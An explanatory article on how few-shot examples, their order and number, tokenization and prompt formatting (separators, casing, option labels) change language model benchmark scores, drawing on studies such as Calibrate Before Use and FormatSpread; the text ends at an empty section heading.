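# How few-shot examples and prompt formatting change language model benchmark results

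## What a benchmark score depends on

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. Developers and researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They put the same questions to each model, mark the replies and publish the percentage correct. That percentage depends on the model, the questions and the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Small changes to the prompt can change the score a great deal. When Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues put a hyphen after the negative prefix in words such as "unintended" (*Revisiting subword tokenization*, 2024), one model's accuracy at detecting negation rose by 19 points, which moved it from last of three to first.

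### The parts of a prompt

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models, uses an MMLU anatomy question as a running example. Here, a complete prompt ends with the same question. The instruction and the two easier questions are invented.

```
Choose the correct answer: A, B, C or D.

Question: Which organ pumps blood around the body?
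A. Liver
B. Heart
C. Lung
D. Kidney
Answer: B

Question: Which of these bones is in the leg?
A. Femur
B. Humerus
C. Ulna
D. Sternum
Answer: A

Question: Which of the following terms describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state?
A. Anabolism
B. Catabolism
C. Tolerance
D. Homeostasis
Answer:
```

The top line is the instruction. The two solved questions after it are few-shot examples, which show the model the task and the expected answer format. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. "Question" and "Answer" are field names, and the colon and space after each form the separator. The blank line between examples is the delimiter. The letters A to D, with their full stops, are the option labels.

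The prompt ends at the last "Answer:" so that the model will supply the answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this practice dates from early models, which could do little except continue a text. When a prompt contains several solved questions and then an unsolved one, the natural continuation is the answer to the last one.

Take away the particular questions, options and answers, and what remains is the template, the fixed wording and layout into which the evaluator inserts each question of the benchmark in turn. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write the assembly as a formula. With two examples it reads

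*instruction · c · p(D₁) · c · p(D₂) · c · p(D₃)*

where *p* lays out a single question, *D₁* and *D₂* are the solved examples, *D₃* is the question to be answered, with its answer field empty, and *c* is the delimiter.

### Four things that fix the number

The score is a function of the model *m*, the question set *Q*, the prompt template *t* (with its instruction and examples) and the scoring rule *r*:

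*S(m, Q, t, r) = average of r(m(t(q)), a) over all questions q in Q*

Here *t(q)* is the full prompt for question *q*, and *m(t(q))* is the model's output. The scoring rule *r* compares that output with the known answer *a* and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The benchmark score also depends on how these results are averaged. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that MMLU results shift by several percentage points when averaged over subjects instead of questions.

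Evaluators commonly use one of two scoring rules. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, here the four letters, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Or they can have the model write a reply and use a program to extract the answer, but a correct answer then counts as wrong if the program does not recognize its form. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparing probabilities is more common for models that have only had their first, general training on text, while matching written answers is standard for models with further training. Many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its probabilities, so evaluators sometimes have to use written answers.

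A published score is the result for one particular setup, and the same model can score very differently in another. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a short passage, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports 79.1% for OPT-175B, a 2022 model, when each possible answer was in a separate zero-shot prompt, with no solved examples. The model scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when a single prompt listed all the answers after five solved examples. Both the layout and the number of examples changed, so these two scores don't show how much each change contributed to the 49-point gap.

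In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe a fixed prompt format as an "administration choice", like the conditions under which a school sets an exam. They also distinguish two meanings of "replication". Rerunning the same template tests whether the computation gives the same number again. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the solved examples tests whether the measurement stays reliable under those changes, and a benchmark can pass the first test but fail the second.

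### Why the model's input changes when the meaning does not

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, so the model receives numbers instead of letters. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pieces that often appear next to each other into longer ones.

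Frequency decides where the cuts fall, and they often fall where no linguist would put them. Truong and colleagues compared how several tokenizers split the rare word "anticlinal":

| Model | Tokens |
|---|---|
| BERT | anti, clin, al |
| GPT-4 | antic, l, inal |
| Llama 2 | ant, ic, l, inal |

Only BERT's tokenizer keeps the prefix "anti" in one piece. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, treat a model and its tokenizer as a single system in evaluation, so *m* in the formula includes both.

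Spaces can also change the tokens a model receives. Many vocabularies contain the same word twice, with and without a space in front, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that the two entries have different ID numbers and different representations inside the model. "Answer: B" and "Answer:B" can therefore end in different tokens, even though the letter looks the same to a reader. Tokenizers also differ in how they treat repeated spaces. Some reduce every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to a single space, as *TokSuite* (2025) describes, and others preserve them all. Doubling a space can therefore change one model's input but not another's. A tokenizer that shortens these runs would also remove the blank lines in the anatomy prompt.

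Model output is especially sensitive to how a prompt ends. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of a model continuing "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model completes the proverb, but not if a space is added to the end of the prompt. In training text, the space is usually in the same token as the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a bare space is an unusual sequence for the model. More generally, according to *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), models learn probabilities over sequences of tokens, and the end of the prompt forces a token boundary that biases the prediction. Biderman and colleagues' program handles trailing spaces by moving them from the prompt to the answer.

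An altered prompt can still be very similar to the original. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how small changes to prompts affect scores, converted original and altered questions into vectors and found an average cosine similarity of 0.962, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A separate model produced the vectors, so the figure does not describe what happens inside the models under test. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the last internal layer of one tested model, LLaMA-2-7B. It could identify which of ten layouts a prompt had with at least 98% accuracy on every one of 31 tasks, so the layout clearly affects the model's internal state, whether or not it changes the answer.

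### When two prompts are equivalent

To show that a model is sensitive to form, an evaluator needs prompts that differ only in form, but researchers define form differently. Sclar and colleagues construct equivalent formats that have the same fields, with the same names and in the same order, and differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization and the style of the option labels. If the labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

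Romanou and colleagues consider a change to a prompt meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They accept that two such prompts may mean the same thing to a person but be split into completely different tokens.

Neither test quite isolates form, because the first excludes most rewording and the second allows additions. A stricter version of the second test works better. Under it, two prompts are equivalent if they have the same correct answer and give a careful reader the same information for finding it.

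A new separator passes easily. Whether the prompt has "Answer: " or "Answer - ", the reader learns nothing new.

Paraphrased questions can be good enough to use, but someone has to check them. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write paraphrases and asked three annotators to rate them from 1 to 5; about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. They also raise the possibility that even a faithful paraphrase is easier than the original, since a language model that rewrites a question tends to standardize its language.

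Typos rarely change a question's meaning. In the same study, GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or words run together or split, and found five in which the change had damaged something essential. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The damage occurs when a change affects words that the question's logic depends on, such as "greater than". A typo can also remove a negation, since "unintended" becomes "intended" when it loses two letters. The study's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which would make a question harder for a person to read too, even with all the information still there.

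It is hard to judge whether a prompt with an added definition is equivalent to the original. Truong and colleagues asked models whether a given word contains negation, first zero-shot and then with a prompt that defined "negation" and gave two solved examples. They added the explanation to prevent confusion with negative sentiment. The correct answers stay the same and nothing is removed, so Romanou and colleagues, who count added explanations as meaning-preserving, would accept the change. But the definition does add information. "Fearless" contains a negative suffix and is a compliment, so a reader without the definition might reasonably say that it is not negative. If a model's score rises with the definition, the original question may have been ambiguous to the model, which is a different finding from sensitivity to punctuation. Few-shot examples also add information, so a few-shot prompt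 is not equivalent to a zero-shot prompt, but two prompts with the same examples in a different order are equivalent.

### Spread and rank correlation

In this example, three models answer the same questions under three equivalent prompts, with the same scoring rule. The figures are invented and give the percentage correct.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 78 | 66 | 14 |
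| Model Y | 74 | 76 | 75 | 2 |
| Model Z | 70 | 60 | 71 | 11 |

Sclar and colleagues define the spread as a model's highest score minus its lowest across a set of equivalent prompts. Trying more prompts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread measured on a handful of prompts is a minimum. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 prompt layouts to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks.

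Rank correlation measures how far two prompts put the models in the same order. Romanou and colleagues use Spearman's version,

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places under the two prompts. Prompts 1 and 2 both give the order X, Y, Z, so every *d* is 0 and *ρ* is 1. Prompt 3 gives Y, Z, X. Compared with prompt 1, X drops two places while Y and Z each gain one, which makes *Σd²* equal to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and *ρ* equal to 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

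A model's score can vary widely between prompts without changing the ranking. Model Z loses 10 points between prompts 1 and 2 but stays third. If two models are one point apart, however, a two-point change in one model's score can swap them. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of these differences, and with few models it has only a few possible values. For three models without ties, these are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. For six models, the number that Romanou and colleagues ranked, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94.

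A developer who published only the results for prompt 1 would report X six points ahead of Y, but Y has the higher average over all three prompts, 75.0 to 74.7.

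## Few-shot examples: how many, which ones and in what order

An evaluator writing a few-shot prompt must decide how many solved examples to include, which ones, in what order, and how often each answer appears. In the anatomy prompt above, the examples have the answers B and then A, and the correct answer to the final question is D. A model with a strong tendency to repeat the latest answer would choose A and get the question wrong, even if it could define homeostasis.

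A single example is often enough to show a model the answer style, such as one letter after "Answer:". Further examples can teach it more about the task, such as where a benchmark draws the line between a three-star and a four-star review, but what they add depends on which ones the evaluator selects. Reordering the examples adds no information, so ideally it would not change the score. The balance of answers can push a model toward one label, and this balance is easy to change by accident because adding or replacing an example usually alters it. An experiment that goes from two examples to three without controlling for balance therefore mixes the effect of the changed balance with the other effects of the added example.

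### Why GPT-3 favored some answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured these effects on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Much of their work used SST-2, a benchmark in which a model labels sentences from movie reviews as Positive or Negative. The two labels are about equally common, so guessing scores about 50%. The researchers drew ten sets of four examples and tested a small version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, on all 24 orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With the same two reviews as the only examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

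Zhao and colleagues attribute this instability to three biases. One is majority label bias, a tendency to give the most common answer among the examples. This bias can make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, where a model sorts texts into 14 topics, the small GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's topic.

Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. The researchers counted how often the model answered Positive after different sequences of labels. When two positive examples came before two negative ones, the model strongly favored Negative. After three positive examples and then one negative, it answered Negative nearly 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority. The pattern was similar on LAMA, where models complete factual statements such as "Obama was born in". The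 model overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points, the second's by 8.3, the third's by 14.3 and the fourth's by 16.1.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favor words that are frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the benchmark has equal numbers of each. The test was zero-shot, so leaving out the examples can't remove this bias.

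Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, propose a mechanism for the first two biases. They studied Llama-7B and GPT-J, two older open models, using the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". They focused on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In each model they found 12 heads that mattered most, six for each label. Disabling the six for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. On their account, these heads compare the new item with each example and pass on that example's label, weighted by similarity. A label with more examples collects more total weight, which would produce majority label bias. The researchers suspect that recency bias comes from the way models encode position. Adjusting the heads based on this theory reduced majority label bias by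 22% and recency bias by 17%.

### Correcting for the bias

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias of a particular prompt and divides it out:

1. Keep the instruction and the examples, but put a content-free input such as "N/A" in place of the question.
2. Record the probability *cᵢ* that the model assigns to each label *i*. Without bias, all of these would be equal.
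3. Put the real question back and record the new probabilities *pᵢ*.
4. Divide each *pᵢ* by *cᵢ*, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the label with the highest value.

Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to Positive and 0.3 to Negative when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. Without calibration, the answer for the review is Positive. Calibration divides the review's probabilities by those for "N/A", which gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. These rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61, so the calibrated answer is Negative.

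With two labels, this amounts to moving a cutoff. The review now counts as positive only if the model gives that label a probability above 0.7, instead of 0.5. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 labeled many negative reviews as positive under the usual cutoff, but that a cutoff of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. The model could tell positive and negative reviews apart, but the usual cutoff lowered its accuracy.

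Calibration made a large difference on some benchmarks. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, it raised the largest GPT-3's score from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples. The standard deviation across different sets of examples, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. In some tests the small GPT-3 with calibration beat the largest one without it, by up to 19.3 points, although the largest has more than 50 times as many parameters.

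Calibration works only where the evaluator can see the label probabilities, and it adds an arbitrary choice of content-free input. With one example on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input and 79.4% with "the man."

### Good orders do not carry over between models

An order of examples that works well for one model can work badly for another, so evaluators cannot assume that one order will suit every model. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples, two for each label, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down.

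The researchers then ranked the 24 orders by score on each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 175-billion-parameter one was 0.05, so an order's rank on one was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other. They also compared the patterns of labels alone, such as positive, negative, negative, positive, and found that the best patterns differed between models too. A recency bias of the same strength in every model would have favored the same patterns everywhere, so such a bias can't be the whole explanation.

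Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts. But when Lu and colleagues applied calibration to two-example prompts, large differences between orders remained, even though average accuracy rose. Adding examples also raised accuracy on GPT-2, but the variation between orders stayed high and sometimes grew.

Stability also depended on the benchmark. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On Subj, where a model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Because of cost, this part of the study used only two sets of examples, each in 12 orders, so both standard deviations are rough.

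### What examples teach

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The tests covered six models, including GPT-3, and 26 benchmarks, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. The small losses suggest that the models learned little from the examples about which answers go with which questions.

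To find out what the models did use, the researchers altered other parts of the examples:

- They replaced the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated collection. In most of the setups they tested, scores fell by 3 to 16 points.
- They replaced the labels with random English words. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. They fell by at most 2 points under a different scoring method, which compares how probable the text is given each label.
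- They removed the pairing, leaving only texts or only labels. Scores were then close to those with no examples at all, or worse.

Min and colleagues conclude that examples mostly convey what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how the two are laid out in the prompt. The model has already learned, roughly, from training that a glowing review goes with "positive". This conclusion is compatible with the biases in GPT-3, since a model can pick up the set of labels, and favor some of them, regardless of whether each example is labeled correctly.

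The result has exceptions. On a benchmark of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that systematically reversing the correct labels substantially lowers classification scores. Reversal is a harsher test because random labels are still right some of the time.

The effect of swapping the labels in few-shot examples seems to depend on the number of examples. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) studied how well models detect advertisements for illegal goods and services in search results and on Twitter. In one experiment, they swapped the labels "benign" and "illicit" in the examples given to Mistral-7B, a small open model. With fewer than 16 examples, the model did worse with the swapped labels than with the normal ones. With 32 or more, it did about as well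 or slightly better. It had learned a rule that contradicted the meaning of the labels, and it could only have learned that rule from the examples. When the researchers removed the labels from 32 examples, the model did worse than with no examples, and it wrongly flagged 42% of harmless posts instead of 8%.

A model mostly uses a handful of examples to identify which familiar task to perform, but it can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few dozen. Five-shot and 50-shot scores on the same benchmark may therefore measure somewhat different abilities.

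### Order and number in newer models

Later experiments have found smaller order effects than the 39-point range in GPT-3. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of order and selection on 15 models, most of them small open ones. For each benchmark, the researchers drew ten sets of examples and tested each set in ten orders. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the set changed. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about 6 points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison.

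Selection mattered more than order when models had to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the selection of examples changed and 1.4 when their order changed. For GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, order mattered slightly more than selection across the benchmarks. Li and colleagues found good orders by testing up to 128 on separate practice questions, but an order that worked well on GSM8K did no better than average on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark.

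Wu and colleagues measured how order effects change as the prompt grows. They repeatedly shuffled the same examples and recorded Mistral's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the illegal advertisements and raises few false alarms. The table gives the standard deviation of the F1 score across shuffles.

| Examples | Two labels | 13 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.031 | about 0.018 |
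| 8 | 0.048 | about 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.015 | about 0.018 |
| 64 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

With two labels, the order of the examples mattered more with eight examples than with four, but much less with 64 than with either. With 13 labels, the effect of order hardly changed as the number of examples grew. Even 64 examples provide only about five per label, which may be too few for the differences to average out.

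The low figure for 64 examples comes from random shuffles, which rarely put all the examples of one label together. When Wu and colleagues grouped the examples by label, accuracy fell noticeably with 32 or more examples. Putting the illegal advertisements last made the model flag more harmless posts, and putting the harmless posts last had the opposite effect. Recency bias can therefore occur even in a long prompt, and an evaluator who takes examples from a file sorted by label could introduce it without knowing.

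Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, varied the number of examples while keeping the labels balanced. Six models classified 300 patient messages as needing self-care, a routine appointment, prompt review by a clinician or emergency care. The prompts had zero examples, four (one per label) or 12 (three per label, including the original four). The scores are macro-F1, the average of the four labels' F1 scores, so the rare emergency label counts as much as the common ones.

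| Model | 0 examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
| Average | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

The models' average score barely changed with four examples, then rose by 0.050 with eight more. Four of the six models did worse with four examples than with none, while Qwen3-8B did best with four. Qwen3-8B ranked first with no examples but third with 12, where Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first. The rank correlation between the results with no examples and those with 12 is 0.77.

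These differences are uncertain, and the change of leader could be chance. With 12 examples, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.413 to 0.532 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.385 to 0.488 for Qwen3-8B. Zhou and Li also used the same few examples throughout, and a different set of four might have helped where these hurt. They chose clear cases that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labeled with high confidence and people had then checked. These examples may suit Claude Haiku 4.5 better than the other models, though the study did not test this.

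Several models that take images as well as text lose accuracy when the prompt contains examples, according to *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026). In three of them, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first example accounted for 86–100% of the total loss. Two small SmolVLM models lost almost no accuracy at first, then declined gradually as more of their answers were malformed. An evaluator who compared only four examples with eight would miss most of the loss in those three models.

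### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained partly by reinforcement learning to produce correct results, write out a long chain of working before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the first open reasoning models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. The paper still reports a three-shot score on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

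OpenAI's advice is milder. Its guide, *Reasoning best practices*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding them if needed, because reasoning models often do well without them. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, which covers prompting in general, instead recommends using examples to make prompts more reliable and to control the form of the output.

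Poor examples could explain DeepSeek's finding. Many benchmarks come with worked solutions that people wrote for weaker models, and a reasoning model might do worse by imitating them. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with better examples, using detailed solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they put the most similar solved problems in the prompt. They tested five models, including two trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

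All five did worse with the examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1–5%, and three lowered it by 4–8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its figures are less precise.

Wang and colleagues identified two reasons why examples lowered accuracy. Models sometimes mistook a similar-looking problem for the same one and copied its steps. In one case, the example and the test question both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied the example's split of the digits into two groups with sums of about 18, although the new question was about divisibility by 22. In other cases, a model failed to apply a useful method from the example. When the researchers let models reason with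 an example in the prompt and then removed it before the final answer, accuracy partly recovered but stayed below the zero-shot level, which suggests that much of the harm happens during the reasoning.

Choosing similar problems probably made copying more likely. Most benchmarks use the same examples for every question, so these losses may overstate the usual effect. The tested models were also small, open and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

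Reasoning models gain a lot from examples on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full DeepSeek-R1 model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. Examples probably help more here than on competition problems because the boundary between neighboring levels is a convention, and the model can't work out by reasoning alone where the benchmark puts it. The model can work out the answer to a competition problem, so examples help less and can hurt performance.

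### Do more examples make an evaluation fairer?

A common argument for adding examples runs as follows:

1. A model should not lose marks for misunderstanding the task or answering in an unexpected form.
2. Solved examples show the task and the form.
3. More examples show them better.
4. All models get the same examples, so they all get the same help.
5. Therefore, more examples make the comparison fairer.

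The opening premise is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge or skill, but it does not apply if the benchmark is also meant to test whether a model follows a plain instruction.

Min and colleagues' results support the claim that examples show the task and the form, but scores rose little beyond eight examples, which weakens the claim that more examples show them better. Models learn form quickly, and Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that examples may teach strong models little else. The case for more examples is stronger when there are many labels or the labels follow an unfamiliar convention. With 13 labels, Wu and colleagues' models were still improving at the largest numbers of examples tested, up to 128. But adding examples sometimes lowered the score in the triage results and for both the image models and the reasoning models.

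The same examples do not help every model equally. In the triage study, the best number of examples improved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.101 over its zero-shot score and DeepSeek-R1-7B by 0.020. Lu and colleagues' near-zero correlation is stronger evidence, because the examples were identical and only their order changed. An order that suits one model gives that model an advantage, even though every model receives the same text.

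A large, well-shuffled set of examples can make results depend less on the order of the examples, at least when there are few labels, and Wu and colleagues' two-label results support this. It does not help a model that reasons worse with any examples at all, and a longer prompt gives that model more to copy.

Evaluators can reduce the role of luck by drawing several sets of examples at random, shuffling each one and reporting the variation along with the average. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024), a review of 415 papers, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova warn that changing the random seed, the number that fixes such random choices, can produce a completely different ranking of models. Publishing only the best result from several seeds can create the appearance of progress. Including a zero-shot score shows whether the examples helped at all. *When Correct Demonstrations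 Hurt* (2026), which tests the effect of altered examples, includes one for this purpose.

Using only zero-shot prompts would also bias the comparison, because it favors models that already produce the expected answer format. Even with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was biased toward "book" over "artist".

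## Wording, punctuation and layout

After choosing the examples and their order, an evaluator must still decide on their wording, punctuation and layout. The table shows five changes to the anatomy prompt, none of which changes the correct answer.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which organ pumps blood around the body? | What is the name of the organ that pumps the body's blood? |
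| Casing | Answer: B | ANSWER: B |
| Separator | Answer: B | Answer - B |
| Option labels | B. Heart | II. Heart |
| Delimiter | A blank line between examples | An exclamation mark between examples |

New option labels also require changes to the answers in the examples, so "Answer: B" becomes "Answer: II".

A program can generate thousands of variations in casing, separators, labels and delimiters without anyone checking each one, because these changes don't affect the wording of the question. Paraphrases do need checking, which makes studies of wording harder to interpret.

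### How FormatSpread searches for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a program that estimates the highest and lowest scores a model can get on a task when only the prompt format changes. It generates formats from a grammar and searches for the extremes without running every format on every question.

The basic unit of the grammar is a field such as "Passage: [text]", made of a name, a separator and a slot for the content. Further rules join fields together and number the options in a list. To produce a format, the program picks a value for each of these features:

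- the separator after a field name, such as a colon, a dash, a double colon or a line break
- the spacing between fields
- the casing of field names
- the numbering of options, such as 1, A, a, I or i
- the marks around an option's number, such as (A), [A] or A.
- the space between a word like "option" and its number

Some rules keep the resulting formats natural. If two separators match in the original format, they change together. A line break can follow a field name only if the fields are on separate lines. The researchers checked that the grammar could reproduce the formats people wrote for more than 100 tasks.

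They then took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Of these, 34 are text classification tasks and 19 are multiple-choice. For each task, they kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed.

Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 answers for one model on one task. FormatSpread reduces this by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of many slot machines by playing them. Each format is a machine and each correct answer is a win. The method for choosing what to play next, Thompson sampling, works as follows:

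1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. At the start, every distribution is centered on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions it has not yet had.
4. Update that format's distribution with the results, and go back to step 2 until half the budget is gone.
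5. Use the other half to look for the worst format in the same way, testing the lowest draw each time and keeping everything learned so far.

The distributions are Beta distributions with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). If the original format scores 80%, every format starts at Beta(20, 5). A format that then gets 12 of 20 questions right moves to Beta(20 + 12, 5 + 8) = Beta(32, 13), with a mean of 71%. It will rarely produce the highest draw, so the search for the best format will rarely test it again.

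With a budget of 51,200 answers, this method came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally, at 160 questions per format, came within 4 points, and a rival bandit method came within 11 points.

Scores do not change smoothly from one format to the next, so a simpler search that starts from one format and keeps any single change that helps would not work. In a test of chains of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single change, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about 33% of the chains, the same rate that shuffling the three scores at random would give.

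### Typical and extreme spreads

The models in this study are from 2023 or earlier, so its results are out of date. The results also come from different setups, which makes the medians hard to compare.

| Models | Formats per task | Scoring | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon models | 10 | Probabilities | 7.5 | over 70 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | 320 | Probabilities | 17.1 | 87.6 |
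| GPT-3.5 | 320 | Written answers | 6.4 | 56.2 |

The study's best-known figure is a 76-point difference for LLaMA-2-13B between the best and worst formats on the most sensitive task. That is about ten times the median spread of 7.5 points, though it is not the largest in the paper. A format picked at random usually lowers the score much less. On a typical task, the standard deviation across 500 formats was about 4 points.

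The medians are still large enough to matter, and for LLaMA-2-70B a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points. GPT-3.5 seems to have been steadier than the open models. Its median came from 320 formats, scored by matching written answers. The open models had median spreads of 12 to 28 points under the same scoring rule, even with only 10 formats.

Some very small changes had large effects. In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to say whether a short passage involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. It scored 4.3% with the field names "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Picking one of the four labels at random would score 25%, so with the colons the model must have been strongly biased toward wrong labels. The effect also depends on the scoring rule. When Sclar and colleagues matched the model's written answers to the correct labels instead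 of comparing probabilities, the version with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%.

In other tasks, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%, and relabeling two sentences from [I] and [II] to [A] and [B] raised it from 36.0% to 61.4%. The researchers chose these cases because they were striking. In a random sample of single changes, 11% moved the score by at least 5 points when the model was scored by probabilities, and 24% did when it was scored by its written answers.

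To test whether such results support general rules, such as "always use a colon", the researchers ran LLaMA-2-7B with 500 formats on each of 31 tasks and grouped the scores by one feature at a time. They counted a feature as making a difference on a task if any two of its values, such as a colon and a dash, gave score distributions whose middle halves did not overlap. The separator met this test on 43% of tasks, the numbering style on 45%, casing on 3%, and the marks around option numbers on none. Under a stricter test that compares almost the whole range of scores, the separator still made a clear difference on 22% of tasks and casing on none. The separator is therefore of some use in predicting scores. Changing the casing can move a score by 10 points, but whether it raises or lowers the score depends on the rest of the format.

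A format that works well for one model often works badly for another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format did better on both models in only 61% of pairs.

Changing the prompt format can reverse a comparison between two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, the loser had about a one in seven chance (0.141) of winning by at least 2 points with a different format. The chance was almost the same (0.140) for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Both differences were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, so noise does not explain most of them. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, this was true of 47% of reversals.

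### One character between the examples

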